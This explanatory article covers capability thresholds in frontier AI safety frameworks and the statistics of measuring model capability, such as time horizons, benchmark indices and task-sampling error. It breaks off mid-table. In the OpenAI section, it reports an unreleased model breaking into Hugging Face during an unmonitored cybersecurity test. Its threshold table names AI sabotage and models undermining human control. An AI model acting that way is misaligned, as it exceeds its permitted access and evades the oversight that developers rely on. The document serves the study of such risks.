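# Capability thresholds in AI safety policy and the uncertainty of measured capability levels

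## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

In AI safety policy, a capability threshold is a stated level of a dangerous capability at which an AI developer must respond by strengthening safeguards, tightening security, delaying release or halting training. The capability may be helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or doing AI research without human researchers. Developers set out their thresholds in public documents called frontier safety frameworks, "frontier" being the industry's word for the most capable current models. The main examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers models from its Google DeepMind laboratory. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own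 that December.

Thresholds are appealing because they match safeguards to the danger a model poses. Strict security and aggressive filtering of requests slow down research and annoy customers, and a weak model does not need them. So the developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a given capability. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found other recurring elements, including a commitment to stop development if a capability arrives before its safeguards and an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model.

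All of this depends on knowing what the model can do, which nobody can observe directly. Developers test the model on a limited set of tasks and infer the rest, so a different set would have produced a different answer. Evaluators usually run successive models on the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks can make every model look stronger, or every model look weaker, than it is. A model's absolute capability level may therefore be uncertain by a factor of two or more, even when the rate of improvement between models is fairly clear. How much this matters for policy depends on what the thresholds are and how heavily decisions rely on test scores.

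### One threshold, from wording to decision

OpenAI has two capability tiers, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and it must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

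In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it has either of two abilities. The first is to find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention. The second is to invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

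In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced for the first time that it could not rule out the Critical level for a model, the forthcoming Astra. It reached this conclusion after several days of internal evaluations and some expert assessment. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and it extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

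OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, and a hold on the largest planned run. The threshold was only part of the reason. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. Thresholds are meant to prevent underestimates like this from leaving a model without a safeguard.

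OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) gives the evidence for the final decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes exploits for known vulnerabilities. A model's level can't be determined from a perfect score, since a much stronger model would get the same one. OpenAI also worried that the test's answers might have been in Astra's training data (contamination), so it built a new version from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-day flaws during the test. Experts then had it work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host machine once the browser opened an HTML file, and another that gave an unprivileged account full control.

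None of this measures the threshold directly, because the threshold covers "many" critical systems and "all severity levels", while the published evidence covers only a browser, a browser engine and an operating system. OpenAI used judgment to decide what that evidence implied about the wider class of targets. The judgment looks reasonable, given how heavily the makers of such software defend it, but a benchmark score probably could not have replaced it.

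Astra was slowed down by OpenAI's statement on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical threshold, rather than by the later formal finding that the model was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) likewise dates the slower release to August. OpenAI's framework allows for this, since it commits the company to begin work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal determination. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it had already restarted the large training run on August 28, and the same post declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on September 3. The formal finding did bring limits on access, since OpenAI at first reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

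### The current thresholds

A developer could state a threshold as a test score, a description of something the model can do in the world, or a rate at which AI progress speeds up. Here are shortened versions of the three companies' current thresholds.

| Developer | Threshold | Substance | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in obtaining and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Ability |
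| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to, for example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing, toward catastrophes far worse than COVID-19 (version 3.0 wording) | Ability |
| Anthropic | High-stakes sabotage opportunities | Heavy reliance on the system, wide access to sensitive assets, and enough autonomy and subterfuge to make sabotage with catastrophic consequences plausible | Ability, plus use |
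| Anthropic | Automated R&D in key domains | Automation or dramatic acceleration of large, top-tier research teams; in practice, two years of 2018–2024 AI progress within one year | Rate |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, High | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Ability |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle alone | Ability |
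| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, through automated operations or automated discovery and use of vulnerabilities | Ability |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Zero-day exploits across many hardened critical systems, or new end-to-end attacks from a broad goal | Ability |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement, High | Equivalent to a very good mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Ability |
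| OpenAI | Self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new model generation in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Ability or rate |
| Google | CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) uplift 1 | Help to low- to medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Ability |
| Google | CBRN uplift, tracked level | Help to the same actors, with a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Ability |
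| Google | Cyber uplift 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Ability |
| Google | Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematic and substantial changes to people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Ability |
| Google | Stealth and situational awareness, tracked level | Enough of both that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | Ability |
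| Google | Machine learning R&D acceleration 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Rate |
| Google | Machine learning R&D automation 1 | Full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Ability |

Of the seventeen thresholds, fourteen describe an ability, and three, all about AI research, are wholly or partly rates of progress. None is a test score. The thresholds depend heavily on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", which have no numbers attached. Two careful evaluators could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model's help to a novice counts as meaningful.

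Two of the thresholds depend on more than the model itself. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how much people rely on a system and what they give it access to, so Anthropic heads that column of its table "Capability or usage threshold". Google's acceleration threshold applies once a model has actually sped up AI development. The same model could reach either threshold at one company but not at another, so no set of tasks given to the model alone could determine whether it has reached them.

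The wording of these thresholds changes often. Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in February 2026 and has revised it three times since. In version 3.1, it clarified that doubling the rate of progress, in the research threshold, means doubling the overall growth of AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.3, released in May, it revised the threshold for novel weapons to fit more closely the threat Anthropic has in mind. Google introduced its Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 to catch significant risks that may appear below its older Critical Capability Levels. It assesses the remaining risk at both tiers, but it must add a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, only at a critical level. It also recommends a degree of protection against model theft for each critical level, from "Security level 2+" for weapons, cyber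 and manipulation to level 4 for full research automation.

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025 and may not last much longer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would develop the framework that sets them further, to reflect future models' capabilities and operating environments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, describes a framework to codify safety cases for training as still in preparation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, covers safeguards by stage (research, internal use, public release). OpenAI nonetheless applied the two-tier wording of 2025 to Astra.

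Frameworks therefore mostly trigger on absolute capability levels. The thresholds do contain comparisons, but with a fixed baseline: the tools of 2021, OpenAI's researchers in 2024, or, for Google's misuse levels, a world without generative AI. A rival's new model doesn't change the threshold, but it can change the response, because both OpenAI and Google allow themselves to consider which similar models are already available and with what protections.

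Developers also compare models to help decide when to assess one closely. Google checks whether a new version is materially more capable than the last one it fully assessed. OpenAI applies its framework to minor updates if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, a purely relative trigger.

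### What the law requires

Governments have begun requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but they let the developers set the thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Providers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that commits them to writing a framework with measurable risk tiers defined by model capabilities.

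None of these rules defines how much help with a weapon is too much. Legislators have set a numerical threshold for the computing power used in training, but it determines which models the rules cover.

A company's published framework and its legal document can be separate texts. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices match the Californian and European rules. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The governance document treats California's "catastrophic" risks and the EU's "systemic" risks together. OpenAI applies the process to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. Anthropic also keeps statutory definitions out of its main policy and deals with them in separate compliance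 documents. A threshold in a voluntary policy may therefore be stricter than anything a regulator can enforce, or may address something else.

### What the test scores are for

If thresholds are defined in words, developers must decide how test scores bear on them. OpenAI explains this most explicitly. It runs every covered model through automated tests, called scalable evaluations, which it says measure "proxies that approximate whether a capability threshold has been crossed". For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that signals the model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, which weighs them with other evidence, such as doubts about a test's quality. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which can involve human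 experts trying to draw out the dangerous behavior, laboratory studies, or work by outside evaluators. It then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

Scores matter most when they are low, because if a model stays under the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. This is in some tension with OpenAI's principle that any one round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since users will later find better tools and prompts for it. OpenAI tries to reduce the underestimate by testing with the strongest settings and with versions of the model that hardly ever refuse. Still, the procedure treats overestimates and underestimates differently. Tests that are too easy make every model look more dangerous than it is, but experts then investigate and may correct the mistake.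 If the tests are too hard in ways that have little to do with the danger, every model looks safer than it is, and nobody is required to investigate.

Outsiders have trouble judging how often this might happen. One critic points out in a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves. Readers have to look those up in the system cards, the reports released with each model.

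Google uses scores mainly as early warnings. It sets an "alert threshold" that a model should reach before each critical level, and calls the gap between the two a safety buffer. The alert can draw on expert opinion as well as test results. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. If Google finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may be to update the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test has become too easy, but it also means that a threshold set in advance can change after a model has reached it. For AI research, Google may instead rely on its own records of how much its models speed up its work. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort than Google does into using models for that purpose.

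Anthropic commits itself to the least detail about its tests. In version 3.0 of its policy, it says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and asks for strong arguments instead. Its earlier policy was more specific, with a checkpoint for autonomy defined by tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that it had replaced the specified placeholder tasks with others it considered better. By February 2026 it was using evaluations mainly to show that models had not reached the threshold for AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

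A score therefore seldom establishes by itself that a model has crossed a threshold. Developers use scores to start an investigation, to inform a judgment, or to conclude that a model is below the threshold. An error in the score does the most damage when a developer relies on it for that last purpose.

### Levels, comparisons and trends

Suppose evaluators have a *task suite*, a fixed collection of software tasks, some of which take a skilled person minutes and others days. They summarize each model by the length of task, in human working time, that it can usually complete. In this invented example, a model released in January manages two-hour tasks and its successor in July manages four-hour tasks. Three different quantities can be calculated from these two numbers.

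A model's *level* is an estimate of its capability on an absolute scale, which is four hours for the July model. A *relative comparison* compares the two models on the same tasks, and here the ratio is two. The *trend* is the rate of growth across successive models, here a doubling every six months.

Suppose the suite is full of tasks that suit AI models unusually well, and that on a fairer selection the two models would have managed one hour and two hours. Both measured levels were then too high by a factor of two. The ratio between them is still two and the doubling time is still six months, because the same error is in both numbers and cancels out. But the error does affect a policy that requires safeguards at three hours. The July model is over that threshold on the original suite and under it on the fairer one. If progress is steady, models reach three hours in mid-April by the first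 measure and in mid-October by the second, a difference of exactly one doubling time.

The cancellation is perfect only because the invented suite misjudges both models by the same factor. Real suites need not be so obliging.

The problem in the example is *task-sampling error*, which arises because a suite is only one of many that its makers could have put together. Running the same tasks again does not reduce this error, because repetition averages out luck in the model's attempts but does not change which tasks are in the suite.

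Statisticians express this uncertainty with a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. Suppose a model passes 30 of 50 tasks, or 60%, and the evaluators drew the tasks independently from a large pool. If *p* is the share of passes and *n* is the number of tasks, the usual approximation for the 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here gives about 46% to 74%. If the developer has set an indicative threshold of 70%, the model scored below it but could well score above it on the whole pool. With 500 tasks and the same pass rate, the interval narrows to about 56% to 64%, and the evaluators can be fairly confident that the model is below the threshold.

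Tasks are rarely independent, though, because suites tend to contain *task families*, groups of similar tasks that a model tends to pass or fail together. In the extreme case, where the 50 tasks form ten families of five and a model always passes or fails a whole family, the evaluators have only ten independent results. The interval then runs from roughly 30% to 90%, which is too wide to be of much use.

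Even a narrow interval accounts only for chance in which test items were drawn from a given pool. If nothing in the pool resembles the practical work of making a weapon or getting through a defended network, evaluators can know a model's score to within a few points and still be wrong about whether it has reached the threshold.

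## How a set of tasks becomes a capability level

METR measures real models in much the same way as the imaginary two-hour and four-hour models in the earlier example. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it has a given chance of success, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human would need, not the time the AI spends, which is typically several times shorter, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

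*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again in November. That update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The procedure below is for Time Horizon 1.1.

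### From tasks to a curve

The 228 tasks belong to 79 families and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person only seconds; one example is picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR rates 31 others at eight hours or more. One eight-hour task in the original suite was to write custom code for a graphics processor to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. A program scores every attempt, so the suite includes only work that a program can check.

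To measure how long each task takes a person, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. The geometric mean suits these times better because they tend to differ by multiples, and Kwa and colleagues found that it also better predicts the models' success.

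Many tasks have no usable human time, because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Human times are scarcest for the long tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. METR had timed people on only 5 of these 31 tasks.

Next the model attempts the tasks using a *scaffold*, software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR chooses the scaffold and adjusts it on a separate small set of tasks. The model usually gets six to eight attempts at each task, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the passing mark at human performance. For the longest machine-learning research tasks, for instance, the mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.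 Reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating.

The repeated attempts add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Of the tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all ended the same way 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent and the fitted success rates correct, that would happen about 60% of the time.

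METR then fits a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the probability *p* that the model completes a task of human length *t*:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. The model has two parameters of its own, *h* and *β*. When a task's length equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted probability of success is σ(0) = 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

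The formula is easier to read in terms of the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), which equal (*h*/*t*)^*β*. If *β* is 1 and a task is twice as long as the horizon, the odds are one to two, or a 33% chance. Each doubling of length reduces the odds by the same factor, whether from ten minutes to twenty or from four hours to eight. This is a simplifying assumption, since difficulty for an AI doesn't rise quite so evenly with the time a task takes humans.

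To choose *h* and *β*, METR looks for the pair that makes the observed results most probable. In a March 2026 note on its modeling assumptions, METR writes the quantity to maximize as a sum over tasks:

Σ *w* [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)]

*S* is the share of attempts at a task that the model passed, and *p* is the probability that the curve gives for that task. The weight *w* is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in the task's family. Each task in a family of four gets a weight of one half, so the family has a total weight of two. That total would be four if every task had a weight of one, or one if every family counted equally. The square root keeps a large family of near-duplicates from dominating the result while still using the information from its extra tasks.

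### A worked example

In an invented example, a model attempts each of six tasks eight times. Two of the tasks are puzzles that form one family, so each has a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

| Task | Human time | Passes out of 8 | Weight | Success rate on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extract data from a log file | 15 minutes | 8 | 1 | 93% |
| Small puzzle | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.71 | 82% |
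| Large puzzle | 1 hour | 2 | 0.71 | 60% |
| Repair a web server | 2 hours | 5 | 1 | 33% |
| Train a classifier | 4 hours | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| Reverse-engineer a program | 8 hours | 0 | 1 | 5% |

The best fit is *h* ≈ 77 minutes and *β* ≈ 1.57. A computer finds these values by successive approximation, and readers can check them against the two conditions that determine them. First, the weighted sum of the observed success rates must equal the weighted sum of the predicted ones, and here both are about 2.46. Second, the two sums must also match after each task's term is multiplied by the logarithm of its length.

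The curve fits two of the tasks poorly. The model did much worse on the large puzzle than the curve predicts, and much better on the web server. No choice of *h* and *β* could match both results, because any such curve gives a two-hour task a lower chance of success than a one-hour task.

The horizon for any other success rate *q* follows from rearranging the success formula:

*t*(*q*) = *h* × (1/*q* − 1)^(1/*β*)

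For a success rate of 80%, 1/*q* − 1 is one quarter, so the horizon is 77 × (1/4)^(1/1.57), or about 32 minutes, a little under half the 50% horizon. Real models have been less consistent than this one. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of roughly 0.8 to 1.

A model with the same abilities would get a different 50% horizon if the suite contained different tasks. If the web server task were left out, the same fit to the other five tasks would give a horizon of 53 minutes. If the large puzzle were left out instead, the small one would get full weight and the horizon would be 98 minutes.

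### The interval around a horizon

A single task changes the result less in a suite of 228, but the same problem remains, and METR estimates its size with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. A computer builds a new suite by drawing 79 families at random from the real 79, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families come up more than once, and each has about a 37% chance of being left out. The computer redraws the tasks within each family and the attempts within each task in the same way, then recalculates the weights and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and used the range of the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the confidence interval.

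The computer draws whole families first because tasks within a family aren't independent, and drawing them individually would make the interval too narrow.

For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper end is 2.3 times the estimate, compared with 4.4 times on the older suite, which had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. When a suite has few long tasks, some of the redrawn suites contain almost no tasks that the model fails, and the fitted horizon rises sharply. This problem gets worse as models improve. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1.

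The interval shows only how much the horizon might have differed with another suite of the same size, made up of tasks of the same kind, and with different luck in the attempts. It does not allow for errors in the human times, because every redrawn suite uses the same time for a given task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, added the uncertainty in those times and found that the intervals widened by 14%. Random error in the human times therefore adds fairly little to the interval, but this does not rule out a larger effect from a bias in the same direction across many tasks.

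The redrawn suites also contain only tasks that METR already has. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback, scarce resources or a changing environment, to see how far real work might differ from them. The average task had 3.2 kinds, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks than length alone would predict.

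The interval also doesn't account for poor *elicitation*, a failure to get the model to perform as well as it can. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks on elicitation for each of two models, OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used the same scaffolds for the other models with at most minor changes. They call their results a reasonable lower bound, so a model's true level may lie above the whole interval.

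### Indices without a unit

A time horizon depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, and those times are expensive to collect. A *capability index* combines scores from many existing benchmarks into one number, so it doesn't need human times. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI. It draws on 41 benchmarks and includes only models with scores on at least four of them.

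The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They adapted *item response theory*, a family of statistical models, long used for exams, that estimate the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Their formula for the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* is

score = σ(*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and they chose the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

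A hypothetical example shows how this allows comparison between models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose every slope is 1. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and both can be set to 0. A mid-level model scores 88% on the same benchmark, so its capability is 2, because σ(2) is about 0.88. It also scores 50% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. A new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the new model's capability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. This puts it at 3, three units above the old model.

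The success formulas for the index and the time horizon look almost the same, but they differ mainly in how difficulty is set. METR uses the logarithm of the time humans take and fits each model separately. Epoch infers difficulty from the scores of all the models at once, so a new model or benchmark can shift an old model's ECI even if nobody has retested that model.

Inferring the difficulties also leaves the scale without a fixed zero or unit. The predicted scores would stay the same if Epoch AI added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if it doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes absolute ECI values as meaningless on their own. A company that wrote "160" into a safety policy would also have to say which version of the index it meant and what a model at 160 can do.

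Scores on the index can be converted into hours using METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well (an *R*² of 0.85), and when Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. But the converted hours depend on METR's tasks and human completion times, so any errors in those affect the result.

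The spacing of the scale is also disputed. Epoch treats the scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point difference is equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the intervals come from modeling assumptions, as they do with IQ, where 15 points may not be the same increment of intelligence at the bottom of the scale as at the top. This objection seems right, but it weakens claims about the distance between two models more than claims about which is ahead.

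Anthropic has built a similar index using data on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to a reference entry titled *Epoch AI*. Its index isn't comparable to Epoch's because too few scores connect Anthropic's internal data with Epoch's public data. Kinniment and colleagues also fit an index, the MCI, alongside METR's time horizons.

### A level depends on the tasks as well as the model

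It is natural to talk about a model's horizon as though it were a fact about the model, like its size. Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians, give a formal definition that shows what else is involved. They begin with a task distribution 𝒟, which is the whole population of tasks that a suite's makers might draw from, together with the chance of drawing each one. Every task in it has a human time. For a given AI, let *p*(*t*) be its average chance of success on tasks from 𝒟 whose human time is *t*. Assume that *p* always falls as *t* grows, so that each success rate corresponds to exactly one length. The *q*-time horizon of the AI is then

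th_q = *p*⁻¹(*q*)

or, in words, the human time at which the AI's average success rate on tasks from 𝒟 is *q*. METR's logistic curve is one way of estimating *p*, and other reasonable curves give somewhat different horizons. But even someone who knew *p* exactly would get a different horizon from a different 𝒟.

Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour repair jobs and 20% of one-hour design jobs. If 𝒟 contains equal numbers of each, the average at one hour is 50%, and the model's horizon is one hour. If three quarters of the jobs are design jobs, the average drops to 35%, and on a logistic curve with a *β* of 1, the horizon is about 32 minutes. Both are true horizons of the same model, for two different populations of tasks.

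Real measurements also differ in this way. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with 6.4 minutes on their own suite. o1 had a longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified (51 minutes) than on their suite (39 minutes). Some of the difference comes from the human times, because the benchmark's annotators underestimated how long the easiest issues take an outsider. A horizon is defined partly by human time, so it also depends on who does the timed work. On a handful of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

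An index also depends on which benchmarks it includes, though this is harder to see. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench. An index with more coding benchmarks would therefore tend to favor Claude.

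Nobody has specified 𝒟, the distribution from which METR's tasks are drawn. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, it acknowledged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty than the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them, and that the exercise had shown the importance of defining the distribution. The confidence interval therefore describes how the horizon would vary over repeated draws from an unspecified population. The choice of tasks also affects any threshold stated in hours. How hard it was to reach Anthropic's former two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, for instance, depended on which tasks Anthropic picked and which experts it had in mind.

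## Why errors from the choice of tasks are shared between models

Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Kwa and colleagues tested models on some of METR's own software issues. The simplest one for the maintainers, adding comments to ten Python files, took them less than five minutes, but the models failed it in all 30 attempts. Several tasks like that in a suite would shorten every model's horizon, while several that are slow for people but easy for models would lengthen it. Kwa and colleagues give this as the reason the errors in their horizons are "highly correlated between models", and it is why they trust the slope of their trend more than any single horizon.

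Kwa and colleagues also found that two models' success rates across the tasks in the suite had an average correlation of a little over 0.7. Much of that comes from task length, since every model does better on short tasks. To remove the effect of length, they compared each model's success on a task with the success its fitted curve predicts. The average correlation between two models' deviations from these predictions was 0.38. Models therefore tend to do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks, but each also has strengths and weaknesses of its own.

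### Shift, stretch and own error

The consequences are easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a doubling of the time horizon. Let *L*_m be the true level of model *m*, meaning the base-2 logarithm of the horizon it would have on the whole population of tasks. Let *M*_m be the level that evaluators measure with their suite. A simple way to describe the error is

*M*_m = *L*_m + *a* + *b*(*L*_m − *c*) + *e*_m

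The *shift* *a* is the same for every model. If *a* is 1, the suite makes every horizon look twice as long as it is. The *stretch* *b* is also the same for every model, but its effect depends on the model's level. If *b* is 0.2, every gap between two models looks 20% wider than it is. The stretch has no effect at the reference level *c*, which is set by convention because changing *a* can offset any change in *c*. The *own error* *e*_m is specific to one model and covers both luck in that model's attempts and tasks that happen to suit it.

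Subtracting one model's measured level from another's gives

*M*₂ − *M*₁ = (1 + *b*)(*L*₂ − *L*₁) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁)

The shift has gone, while the stretch and the two own errors remain.

The same thing happens with a trend. Suppose true levels grow steadily by *g* doublings a month, and evaluators fit a straight line to the measured levels by least squares. With *d*_m for the release date of model *m* and *d̄* for the average date, the slope of that line is

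Σ(*d*_m − *d̄*)*M*_m / Σ(*d*_m − *d̄*)² = (1 + *b*)*g* + Σ(*d*_m − *d̄*)*e*_m / Σ(*d*_m − *d̄*)²

The shift contributes *a* × Σ(*d*_m − *d̄*), which is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero. Each model's own error is mostly offset by the others' when there are many models, but the stretch multiplies the whole slope.

The date of crossing a threshold behaves differently. Let *T* be the level of the threshold. With a shift alone, the measured trend reaches *T* when the true level is only *T* − *a*, so the estimated date is wrong by

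−*a*/*g*

The error in the date is the shift divided by the growth rate. The shift doesn't cancel because the threshold stays fixed when the suite changes. If there is also a stretch, the error becomes −[*a* + *b*(*T* − *c*)] / [(1 + *b*)*g*], so the stretch contributes more to the error the further the threshold is from the reference level.

### Ten models

In this invented example, a developer releases ten models, one every four months, each with twice the true horizon of the one before. Levels are given in doublings relative to one hour, so 3 means eight hours and −2 means 15 minutes. One column of measured levels includes a shift of 1 and each model's own error. The last column includes only a stretch of 0.2, with one hour as the reference level.

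| Release month | True horizon | True level | Own error | Measured level, with shift and own error | Measured level, with stretch only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9 minutes | −5 | +0.2 | −3.8 | −6.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 minutes | −4 | −0.3 | −3.3 | −4.8 |
| 8 | 7.5 minutes | −3 | +0.1 | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| 12 | 15 minutes | −2 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| 16 | 30 minutes | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
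| 20 | 1 hour | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 24 | 2 hours | 1 | +0.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 28 | 4 hours | 2 | −0.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
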